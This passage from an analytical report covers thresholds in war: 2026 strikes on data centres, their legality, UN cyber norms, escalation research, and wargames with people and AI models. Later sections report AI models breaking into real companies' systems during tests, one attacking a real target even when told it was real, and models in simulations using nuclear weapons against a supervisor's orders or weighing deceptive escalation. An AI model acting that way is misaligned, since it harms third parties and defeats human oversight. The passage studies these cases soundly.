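Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the strikes. According to state television, the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. State media also argued that the American military was using AI on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's model Claude, to analyse intelligence and simulate battles.

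RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using those buildings, and offers other explanations for the strikes. They hurt Gulf states that had courted American technology companies, and the companies themselves, which matter a great deal to the American stock market. They also made the war directly felt by people who could no longer make payments. These explanations fit the rest of Iran's campaign. ACLED, which collects conflict data, lists data centres alongside airports, ports and gas plants among the non-military targets that Iran struck in the UAE.

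American and Israeli forces also hit data centres. They bombed at least two in Tehran on 5 March in response to the Iranian strikes, according to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. On 11 March a missile hit a data centre belonging to Bank Sepah, a state-owned bank that pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces. The bank was processing those salaries at the time, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). Online banking stopped, but the missile was not the only cause. The Jerusalem Post reported that an apparent cyberattack had disrupted the bank the day before. Citing state media, The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reported that a strike on 6 April damaged the data centre that supports Iran's AI platform, at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran.

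Iran widened its targeting on 31 March by declaring 18 American companies legitimate military targets, and the next day it struck a site in Bahrain, where the interior ministry confirmed a fire, according to the Indian broadcaster News On AIR (2026). The site was the headquarters of the telecoms company Batelco, which hosted Amazon equipment (Al Bawaba, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle's Dubai data center*, 2026). The Revolutionary Guards also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

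In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Bahraini officials said they had intercepted the attack, and Amazon's public status page showed no change, according to International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026). The status page proves little, since its latest update was almost three months old. According to Drecksler's *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026), Bloomberg later found damage at two sites in satellite images, but the images were too coarse to show how bad it was. Even though the target was the size of a warehouse, the two sides publicly disagreed about whether the attack had succeeded.

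### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of war lets an army attack only military objectives, and Additional Protocol I sets two conditions for an object to qualify. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol, but this definition binds them as customary law.

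Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies the test in detail. Whether a commercial data centre passes depends on how an army is using it now or will use it later. The particular building has to serve the military, so Amazon's cloud contract with the Pentagon is not enough. A site that runs targeting software or stores intelligence for planners would pass easily. Having trained a military model in the past would not by itself qualify a site, since bombing the site would no longer hinder the model.

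There is no public evidence that any army was using the Amazon sites hit on 1 March. American rules generally require cloud contractors to keep government data inside the United States or on military premises, unless an official authorises an exception. Running AI models near the battlefield is more plausible than storing data there, because distance causes delays, but nobody has shown that this happened either. Under the prevailing view, an attacker that doubts whether an object is a military target must treat it as civilian. Iran's stated aim of finding out what the buildings did therefore counts against Iran, because an attacker has to establish what a building does before striking it.

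Suppose an army had been using part of the building. On the usual view, the whole building then becomes a military objective, including the servers that handle food deliveries. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the civilian parts counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel do not count it if an attacker cannot hit the military part separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, so on its view the attacker would have to weigh that damage against the military gain and choose a more precise method if one was feasible, such as disabling only the military servers over the network.

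The rule against excessive civilian harm is hard to apply to attacks on cloud data centres. If a second data centre holds the same military data, bombing the first still brings some military advantage, but probably a small one. Civilian services can also move to another data centre, which reduces the harm, though many could not move in time on 1 March. The rule covers the deaths of patients whose hospital has lost its records, but not the mere loss of access to bank accounts. An attacker can seldom foresee any of this, because cloud companies do not publish who their customers are or where each customer's software is running.

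Moffet and Travers conclude that the Iranian strikes were probably war crimes. They add that even a data centre that does some military work may be unlawful to bomb, because bombs cannot hit only the military servers. They are less certain about the strikes on Tehran because they lack information, but think these may also have been unlawful. RUSI reads the law more permissively and holds that an army may attack shared infrastructure under the usual conditions, but it doubts that military use of the Amazon sites would have justified the harm to civilians.

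Abuwasel goes further and treats attacks on such sites as what normally happens to private technology that armies use. The precedent is a 1923 arbitration over undersea telegraph cables that the American navy cut in 1898, during the war with Spain. The tribunal refused to compensate the British owner, whose contracts required it to carry Spanish government messages. The case offers little support for bombing a data centre on suspicion of military use, because it concerned who pays for the damage and the cables' official use was a matter of record.

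On what is publicly known, the case against the 1 March strikes is stronger than the case for them. But it rests on missing evidence, which the armies and companies that could supply it have good reasons to withhold. Bank Sepah raises a different question, because its link with the armed forces was publicly known. The American military's legal manual does not require an object to contribute directly to the fighting, so a bank that pays soldiers might qualify as a lawful target. A study group of the International Law Association calls for a close connection with the fighting, which a payroll probably lacks.

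### Whether "data centre" was a threshold

The first strikes on Amazon attracted notice, as crossing one of Schelling's thresholds should. Both sides had data centres to lose. Moffet and Travers count 15 in Tehran and 23 around Dubai. If the raids of 5 March were a reply, the two sides had exchanged strikes on data centres within a week, which is how a limit might begin.

The war produced no limit on attacking data centres. Iran attacked them on the second day, before anyone had suggested they were off limits, and neither side later offered to spare them if the other did the same. Moffet and Travers give no evidence that American or Israeli commanders chose the Tehran sites because of what had happened to Amazon.

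The two sides' descriptions of their targets suggest that they were thinking in other categories. After the missile hit Bank Sepah, the Revolutionary Guards called for attacks on American and Israeli banks, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the Guards presented the April strike in Bahrain as their first action against enemy "espionage" firms and as revenge for assassinations. The list of 18 companies included Boeing and Tesla alongside Amazon and Google. Israel justified attacks on Iranian universities by alleging that they contained military infrastructure. A strike on the same kind of machine could therefore count as an attack on a bank, a spy agency's contractor or a university.

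Iran also tied its attacks on data centres to different kinds of acts by its enemies. In April a Guards officer threatened Stargate, a huge AI campus under construction in Abu Dhabi, if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The July missiles were supposedly a reply to strikes on an unfinished nuclear power station. This is closer to Schelling's Korean example, in which each side held back in its own way, than to a like-for-like exchange. But the two sides in Korea left certain targets alone for long periods, whereas Iran kept attacking Amazon.

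Data centres are an awkward category for a rule. Servers may occupy a telecoms company's headquarters or a few rooms at a university, and an attacker cannot see from outside whether they run a payroll, a chatbot or an air campaign. A ban on attacking any data centre would still be simpler than a ban on attacking civilian ones, for the same reason that "no gas" was a simpler rule than "some gas". But it would also protect any military software an enemy kept there, so an army losing to that software would have a strong motive to break the ban.

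Large AI campuses may be easier to single out. Cook (2026), in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened American-linked data centres in the Middle East if Washington resumed its attacks. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East* reports that Rezaei meant the sites American companies are building there for AI, and that he promised the "greatest economic crisis of the century". Such a threat gives Iran a reason to leave those sites standing for as long as the United States holds its fire, because once Iran had destroyed them it could no longer use them to restrain American conduct in the war as a whole.

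## The record of cyber operations: attempts to limit attacks by software

Cyber operations are the longest test so far of whether enemies can limit attacks by software. States have been breaking into each other's computers for about forty years, whereas drones and missiles first hit commercial cloud data centres in 2026. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) mentions a case from 1986 in which German hackers searched American networks for missile defence secrets and passed what they found to the KGB.

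### The United Nations norms

In June 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, agreed on 11 "voluntary, non-binding norms" for how states should behave in computer networks. Two of the norms, set out in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), are limits on use:

- **Critical infrastructure.** A state should not conduct or knowingly support an operation that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or stops it from serving the public, if the operation is contrary to the state's obligations under international law.
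- **Emergency response teams.** A state should not harm the information systems of the teams that help another country deal with cyberattacks. It should not use its own teams to carry out attacks either.

The norm on response teams is the clearer of the two. It resembles the protection of ambulances, which an enemy should not attack and an army should not use to carry ammunition. It covers few organisations, and an attacker loses little by sparing them.

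The norm on infrastructure leaves more room for argument. The word "intentionally" excludes accidents, and the reference to international law means that the norm covers only acts that are already illegal. The experts wrote that norms do not limit actions that the law otherwise permits. If an army may lawfully bomb a power station that supplies a military base, the norm does not stop it from switching the station off with software.

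Each state also decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. The experts suggested that governments voluntarily share their views on this. An attacker who does not know what the other side considers critical cannot know exactly where the limit is. The infrastructure norm is therefore closer to Schelling's "some gas" limit than to his clearer "no gas" limit.

The General Assembly welcomed the experts' report without a vote and called on all members to be guided by it, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. Member states have reaffirmed the norms several times since, most recently in the *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025). In that report, they also expressed concern that data centres and cloud services were increasingly vulnerable, and noted that large language models had made malicious operations easier. The Stimson Center reports that,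 to reach consensus, negotiators dropped a reference to a widely supported Red Cross resolution to balance the removal of a proposal for a new treaty.

### The Global Mechanism in 2026

The working group's successor, a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Delegates made 324 statements, according to the United Nations' transcript of the last day, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). According to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), several delegates said AI makes attackers more capable. The session produced plans for further meetings but no new limit on attacks.

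States brought their old disagreements into the UN Global Mechanism along with the old norms. Russia again called for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), while other states think the existing norms are sufficient and want governments to put them into practice. Decisions require consensus, so any member can block them. States also blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), and a single objection, with no reason given, was enough to exclude an applicant. On the last day, Russia protested against an Italian statement on attacks against Ukraine's civilian infrastructure, and Ukraine replied that it was defending itself against Russian aggression.

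Two smaller groups will do the more technical work, one on threats to critical infrastructure and the other on helping countries strengthen their defences. Their first meetings are due from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. EU Cyber Direct expects modest results at first, such as turning a directory of national contacts into a working crisis line.

### Breaches of the infrastructure norm

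The General Assembly adopted its resolution on the norms on 23 December 2015. The same day, intruders took remote control of equipment at Ukrainian power companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for several hours. A second attack caused a blackout in Kyiv a year later. Healey and Jervis attribute both to Russia, whose expert had helped write the norms. The attacks were deliberate, and their immediate effect was to cut off the public's electricity, so they are about as clear a breach as the norm's wording allows.

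In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked hundreds of thousands of computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. A month later another program, NotPetya, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies in many countries and destroyed their data. Western governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. Neither attacker had much control over which organisations its program reached.

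Wartime conduct has been no better. The ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes cyber operations in recent wars that cut power to hundreds of thousands of people and disrupted water supplies, banks and food storage. Hospitals were frequent targets. According to a UN transcript, a speaker from the German Council on Foreign Relations told the UN working group that there was a "huge gap" in carrying out the infrastructure norms.

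### How seldom states have answered with armed force

States have kept much better to a different limit, which is not to answer another state's cyberattack with armed force. In 2020 Healey and Jervis found no case of a state breaking this limit. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, still found that cyber conflict had not escalated into conventional war.

Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, identify two armed responses to cyber operations, both against non-state groups. The United States used drones against the Islamic State in 2015, and Israel bombed Hamas cyber operatives in 2019. Neither response widened the conflict, but both groups had limited ability to escalate.

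The same article cites Brandon Valeriano and colleagues' survey of cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014. Governments responded mostly to minor incidents, and usually with about the same severity. Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen later extended the data to 2016 in a paper for the Cato Institute. They found few attacks that sought a decisive effect, and concluded that attacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them.

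States have sometimes used cyber operations instead of force. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people. He approved an operation against Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond violently.

Researchers can count only the operations that someone has disclosed, and most of those took place in peacetime. Once two states are at war, the distinction between attacking with software and attacking with explosives seems to matter much less. For instance, a missile hit Iran's Bank Sepah a day after an apparent cyberattack on the bank.

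Attacks have also become more serious within cyberspace. Healey and Jervis measure this partly by the size of the main American cyber force, which grew from nobody in 1988 to 25 people in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. Over the same period, operations that had once seemed risky became routine. This roughly fits Schelling's argument, because the line between software and bombs is easy to recognise, but there is no obvious place to stop between a small cyberattack and a slightly larger one.

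### Rival explanations for the restraint

One explanation is that rivals have tacitly agreed on a threshold. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics and Escalation*, call the result "agreed competition". Healey and Jervis summarise the view this way: states design their operations to keep the damage below the level of an armed attack because they share an interest in avoiding war. Surveys give this explanation some support, since Americans were more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after an equally harmful conventional attack.

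Others think cyberattacks do too little damage to be worth a war. If so, leaders may be holding back because the attacks would gain them little, which is also why armies did not use gas in 1939.

Secrecy may also explain the restraint. A government that is unsure who attacked it, or has kept the attack secret, is under less pressure to retaliate. The political scientist Joshua Rovner compares cyber conflict to a contest between intelligence services, which have long spied on each other without starting wars.

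All three explanations predict restraint in peacetime, so the peacetime record cannot show which is right. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is more informative. Russia was already at war and no longer had much need for deniability, yet Lonergan (2022), in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, judged the role of cyberattacks in the first weeks to be negligible. Russia later attacked Ukraine's power grid with missiles and drones on a huge scale, so it was clearly willing to cut off civilians' electricity and evidently found explosives more useful for doing so. This favours the explanation that states hold back because cyberattacks have weak effects. It does not refute the idea of a tacit threshold, because that threshold was only supposed to keep rivals from going to war.

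Healey and Singh draw the less comforting lesson from the same war that much of the earlier restraint depended on states wanting to keep their disputes limited, and they write that sometimes states "just want to hurt".

### Lonergan's account

Erica Lonergan (who published as Borghard in 2019) and Shawn Lonergan developed the argument from weak effects. They give four reasons why cyber operations are poor tools of escalation.

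1. **The right weapon may not exist when a crisis begins.** An attacker first needs access to the target, which can take months of preparation. The best-protected systems are not connected to the internet, and the most reliable way into them is to send a person, which is also the riskiest. Many cyber weapons work only against one kind of system. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, turned up on computers around the world but did destructive damage only at one enrichment plant.
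2. **The effects are uncertain and often small.** A software update can make the weapon useless, and the victim can often restore the system.
3. **Using the weapon has a cost.** A state that turns secret access into an attack usually loses the access, along with the intelligence it was collecting.
4. **Bombs look out of proportion.** If a cyberattack has done limited damage, an air strike is a much more serious step than the attack that provoked it.

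These reasons do not rule out escalation. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Lonergan and Lonergan argue that a state has to be both willing and able to escalate at the moment of decision. They see the greatest danger when a cyber operation appears to threaten the other side's conventional or nuclear forces. Before a war, the victim might take such an intrusion for the start of an attack. During a war, it might fear losing the use of its weapons, and commanders would have less time to find out what had happened. Escalation could also happen without any political decision if a government had loose control over its own hackers or relied on outside groups. The Lonergans still expect few such cases, because the victim would have to notice the operation and identify the attacker with confidence.

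Healey and Jervis are more worried about crises. They accept that cyber operations usually relieve tension in peacetime, but think the effect reverses when war seems likely. Cyber weapons work best by surprise, so each side has a reason to use them before the other closes the gaps in its defences. A paper for the Atlantic Council similarly objects that restraint in ordinary competition is no evidence about military crises. The objection is fair and applies directly to AI in war. Unlike most recorded cases, an intrusion into a targeting system or an early-warning network meets the Lonergans' own conditions for escalation.

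### Why limits on software are hard to police

Spying and attack begin the same way. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the US National Security Agency, recalled that American planners thought spying, defence and attack shared the first 90% of the work. A government that finds an intruder in its power grid cannot tell from the intrusion alone whether the aim is to collect information, prepare for a future war or cut the power immediately. A ban on attacks therefore requires judging the intruder's intention. A ban on all intrusions would be simpler, but it would also prohibit most electronic spying, which the major powers are very unlikely to give up.

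Attribution, or working out who is responsible for an attack, is slow. Investigators compare the attacker's tools, servers and habits with earlier cases, and often need secret intelligence to be sure. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Groups with loose ties to governments make attribution harder. Experts cited by the ICRC have counted dozens of civilian hacker groups taking part in wars between states since 2022.

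The repeated game described earlier gives a rough idea of how much attribution matters. In that game, each side had to give the next round at least a quarter of the weight of the present one for the limit to hold, assuming the victim always knew who had broken it. If the victim identifies the attacker only with probability *q*, and retaliates only then, the required weight becomes 1/(1 + 3*q*). This is 40% if the chance of identification is one half, and 77% if it is one in ten. Poor attribution could therefore break a limit that patient governments would otherwise keep, even if their goals stayed the same.

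Inspections would not help much, because a cyber weapon can lose its value once others know how it works. A state can display a missile and still fire it later, but if it demonstrated a flaw in an enemy's software, the enemy could repair it, sometimes within minutes. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, note that the same problem weakens threats, though when threatened, players in their wargame gave up planned cyberattacks about as often as planned conventional attacks. Since 2018 the American military has exposed rivals' malicious programs by uploading samples to VirusTotal, a public site for checking suspicious files.

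Other groups can also obtain and use exposed weapons. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish tools stolen from the National Security Agency, one of which was used in both WannaCry and NotPetya. A limit on possessing such tools would have to cover files that anyone can copy, and a limit on using them would have to account for programs that spread far beyond their targets. Russia's main target in NotPetya was almost certainly Ukraine, but a company in a neutral country could reasonably regard itself as the victim of a Russian attack.

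### Attacks that no state intended

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. No government had ordered an attack. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

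Meta confirmed a similar accident, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed one too, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

The closest historical parallel is the mistaken bombing of London in 1940, which Britain answered by bombing Berlin. An AI agent could cause the same kind of misunderstanding without a pilot's error or an officer's order. Until now, a victim that traced a sophisticated attack to a government's servers could usually infer that someone in the government intended it. If an agent carried out the attack, the victim must also find out what the agent was told to do and whether it followed those instructions. The best evidence is in the logs of the company or army that ran the agent, and an enemy has little reason to trust those logs.

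The UN norms do not deal well with such cases. Under these norms, states should not "intentionally" damage infrastructure or "knowingly" allow wrongful acts from their territory, but a government whose armed forces lose control of an agent may have done neither. A victim that retaliates for every breach will eventually punish an accident. Even if the chance of an accident were only 5% each month, the chance of a year without one would be about 54%. But if the victim excuses accidents, the other side can attack on purpose and blame its software.

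A government's response after the breach may be better evidence of its intentions. Under another of the 2015 norms, states should respond to appropriate requests to stop malicious activity coming from their territory. One government might shut down the agent within an hour and hand over its logs, while another might not answer. States could send such requests through the UN's contact directory or the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Neither would be much use between enemies that had stopped responding to each other.

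An AI agent may attack a target even when it knows the target is real. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, a model attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Newer models attacked less often, though they also remarked more often that they were being tested. An army could therefore break a limit on attacks even after giving its agents a list of forbidden targets.

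AI also weakens some of Lonergan's reasons for expecting restraint. The ICRC reports that some AI tools can now do complex tasks at every stage of a cyberattack, from finding weaknesses to causing the final effect, and that states are adding AI to their operations. If an agent can gain access in hours, a government is more likely to have a cyber weapon ready when a crisis begins. It would also have less reason to save a secret flaw if its agents could quickly find another. Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws first, and Healey and Singh do not think anyone can confidently predict which effect will be larger.

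In a human–AI war, attacks would be hard to attribute even before either side knew there was a war. A first intrusion by a hostile AI system could look just like a test that had gone wrong or an operation by a foreign government. Humans might blame another country and retaliate against it. They might also mistake an accident for the start of an AI attack, and an AI system trying to keep the peace would have trouble proving that the copy responsible had acted alone.

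## Experiments: how people and AI models treat thresholds

No government has faced the same crisis twice, once with a missile and once with malicious software, so researchers can compare the two by describing one attack to two groups of people and changing only the weapon. They can also put AI models in command of imaginary armies, which provides the closest available evidence of how an AI commanding one side in a war might treat a threshold.

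### Cyberattacks and armed replies

In 2019 Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published a survey experiment on how Americans wanted to respond to cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks that did the same harm. Respondents were much more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack, which suggests they did not judge attacks only by their results. Kreps and Schneider called such dividing lines between types of weapon "escalation firebreaks", another term for thresholds.

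This fits Schelling's view that people react to the kind of weapon as well as to the damage. But survey respondents risk nothing by choosing war, and the public does not give military orders.

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, put a similar question to 735 cadets at the US Military Academy, most of whom will become army officers. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia with casualties among four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. The attack was either armed or cyber, and the attacker was Iran's army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. Cadets then chose one response from a list that ranged from doing nothing, through sanctions and cyber operations, to an armed attack on the state responsible.

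After a cyberattack, 40.7% of the cadets chose to escalate, compared with 5.0% after an armed attack. Much of this apparent reversal of Kreps and Schneider's finding comes from how Sukin and Hedgecock defined escalation. They counted a response as escalation if it moved from software to physical force, or from targeting the insurgents to targeting the state behind them. Cadets who answered an armed attack by Iran's army with an armed attack on Iran were therefore only matching it, and the list of responses offered them nothing stronger.

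The list does not explain the whole result. When the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, cadets choosing at random would have escalated 43% of the time after a cyberattack and 29% after an armed attack. The actual figures were 54% and 9%.

The cadets responded less forcefully to cyberattacks in that they were about 8 percentage points less likely to choose an armed attack on a state. The two experiments agree to that extent, but they differ on how firm the line between software and physical force is. A third of the cadets, who are future officers, answered a cyberattack with physical force, so an enemy could hardly rely on that limit. Only 12% answered an armed attack with a cyber operation.

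Cadets distinguished more sharply between a state and the groups it sponsors. When Iran's own army attacked, 27% wanted an armed attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets given that scenario thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. Cadets mostly explained their choices as proportionate, or as a way to deter further attacks without starting a larger war. States might also face less retaliation for attacks carried out by AI agents, and Sukin and Hedgecock mention the worry that armies could use AI to shift the blame for an attack.

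The experiment covers a single scenario and a single move, with no reply from the enemy. It also leaves out how the cyberattack hurt the soldiers, which some cadets may have found hard to picture. Cadets are more hawkish than civilians, and a lieutenant's preferences can't be assumed to match a president's.

### A cyberattack on nuclear command

Wargames put people under more pressure than surveys do, because players have to argue over a plan and commit to it. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the largest wargame on cyber and nuclear weapons. The 580 players worked in 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of an imaginary country. Just over half the players were senior professionals, and about one in six had nuclear expertise.

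Each team faced an equally strong neighbour that also had nuclear weapons. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and announced that it had taken over. In the second, it invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The researchers varied only two things. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably prevent the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons for a time, and some learned that the enemy had such a weapon to use against them. The plan was for a quarter of the teams to face both conditions, a quarter neither, and the rest one or the other.

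No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and only 9% did in the second, even though 85% of teams launched air attacks and 81% put their nuclear forces on alert. One team described firing nuclear weapons as "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first". A player acting as head of government who pushed for nuclear use reported being overruled and "impeached" by teammates.

Players were much less reluctant to use the cyber weapon. Among teams that had it and were not vulnerable themselves, 45% used it in the first crisis and 82% in the second. Among teams that had it and were vulnerable, 92% used it in the second crisis, so the risk of retaliation in kind did not deter them once the stakes were high. Just over 30% of the teams without the weapon included it in their plans anyway. Many players said it seemed less escalatory than other options, partly because it was covert.

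A team targeted by a cyberattack on its nuclear command could see the attack very differently from the team that launched it. One team planned to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons in response to either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on its nuclear command. Others planned to automate the launch decision so that a cyberattack could not prevent it. A team that considered such a cyberattack a cautious, covert step might have started a nuclear war if it had faced an opponent with plans like these. The Lonergans had identified attacks on nuclear forces as the most dangerous kind of cyber operation, and the players did not agree on how escalatory such an attack was.

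The cyber weapon also seems to have made players bolder. In the second crisis, 21% of teams that had the cyber weapon but not the vulnerability used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of teams that had both. No other teams did. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the pattern in cyber weapon use, because a typical group had fewer than 30 teams, so 21% is only about six.

The teams had no live opponent, so they submitted their plans without facing an enemy's response. The researchers also deliberately described a cyber weapon more effective than a real one is likely to be. The game is therefore good evidence that people find such a weapon tempting, but weaker evidence of how a war would develop after they used it.

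### Small nuclear weapons, in a survey and a wargame

Opponents of the neutron bomb feared that it would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war, and the same fear applies to other small nuclear weapons. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used an online wargame and a survey to test whether this fear is justified.

Three players compete in the wargame SIGNAL for up to five rounds. They score points by building towns and bases, gaining resources and keeping their territory. Two of them have nuclear weapons. In 209 games these players had only large ones, which each permanently destroy six spaces on the map. In another 216 games they also had small ones that destroy a single space, and weapons whose electromagnetic pulse disables whatever is built there.

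The small weapons made almost no difference to how often players used nuclear weapons. Reddie and Goldblum's regression figures imply nuclear use in about 73% of games either way. Players often used nuclear weapons while opponents could still retaliate. Excluding the last round, when nobody could, lowers the figure only to about 61% without the small weapons and 66% with them.

In the survey, 208 people advised an imaginary leader about an enemy military base, a cyberattack from an unknown source and a nuclear threat. About 33% of those who had only large nuclear weapons available recommended a nuclear attack at some point, compared with about 64% of those who also had small ones. About 20% of the second group recommended large weapons, fewer than in the first group, so some people were substituting small weapons for large ones. But the overall increase in nuclear use was much bigger than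 this substitution.

The difference between the wargame and survey results is unlikely to be due to chance. Allowing for the usual margin of error, the small weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by at most about 57% in the wargame but at least doubled them in the survey.

Part of the explanation may be that survey respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's first choice, the figures fell to about 9% and 15%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Small weapons seem to make people more willing to include nuclear use among several recommendations, which is a weaker effect than making it their first choice. The wargame also left less room for an increase, because players were already using nuclear weapons in most games.

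The results of the two wargames differ even more sharply. Players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of SIGNAL games, but only 9% of Schneider and her colleagues' teams did, and only in the more severe crisis. SIGNAL players were individuals competing online for a score, some of them recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and a nuclear weapon was a card that removed pieces of a rival's map. Schneider's players were mostly experienced professionals who discussed an invasion in groups and had no score to maximise. Experimenters can apparently make the nuclear threshold look stronger or weaker by changing how game-like the exercise is.

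For this reason, the comparisons within each experiment are more useful than the overall rates. SIGNAL is weak evidence of how often leaders would use nuclear weapons, but it casts some doubt on the idea that smaller weapons alone would eliminate the nuclear threshold.

### AI models as national leaders

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. On each turn the models could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most models occasionally took violent or nuclear action, often with little warning.

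Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game that simulated a crisis between the United States and China and excluded nuclear weapons. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found that stronger reasoning did not solve the problem, and that models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

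These early studies showed that models escalate, but gave less evidence about which thresholds they recognise. Kenneth Payne of King's College London examined this more closely in *AI Arms and Influence* by setting three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against each other, and against copies of themselves, in 21 simulated crises between nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides secretly chose one of 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, so they had to work out which were more serious.

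In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones meant for the battlefield. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

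The last column overstates how far GPT-5.2 chose to escalate. The simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a harsher one to represent an accident, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a larger campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Gemini chose its single all-out war deliberately.

All three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as different in kind, much as a general would, but they took that step in nearly every game. They mostly did not escalate from tactical strikes to all-out nuclear war. Human leaders have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although some Cold War planners thought a limited nuclear war was possible.

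This matters for Goldstein's question because two sides can know the same weapon categories and still disagree about which boundary counts. An army advised by such a model might fire a few tactical nuclear weapons and believe the war was still limited. An enemy that drew the line at any nuclear use would think the limit had been broken and might respond accordingly. In a human–AI war, this misunderstanding could arise even if the AI side wanted restraint.

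The models also rarely backed down. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its level of violence only 25% of the time. Accidents changed a player's action in 86% of the games, and only that player knew the change was accidental. Some models then considered using the enemy's confusion as cover for a deliberate escalation.

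However, the simulation pushed the models towards escalation. Its instructions gave one of the two leaders a reputation for being unpredictable, so a model playing this "madman" was partly following its script. Some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, and every game produced a winner. Payne also had no human teams in the same simulation, so nobody knows whether people given these roles would have done better. The two wargames with people suggest that this could depend heavily on who the players were.

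Deadlines also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suspects that training made the model prefer restraint, but that this preference no longer held when defeat was otherwise certain. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the deadlines.

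### The same model in three settings

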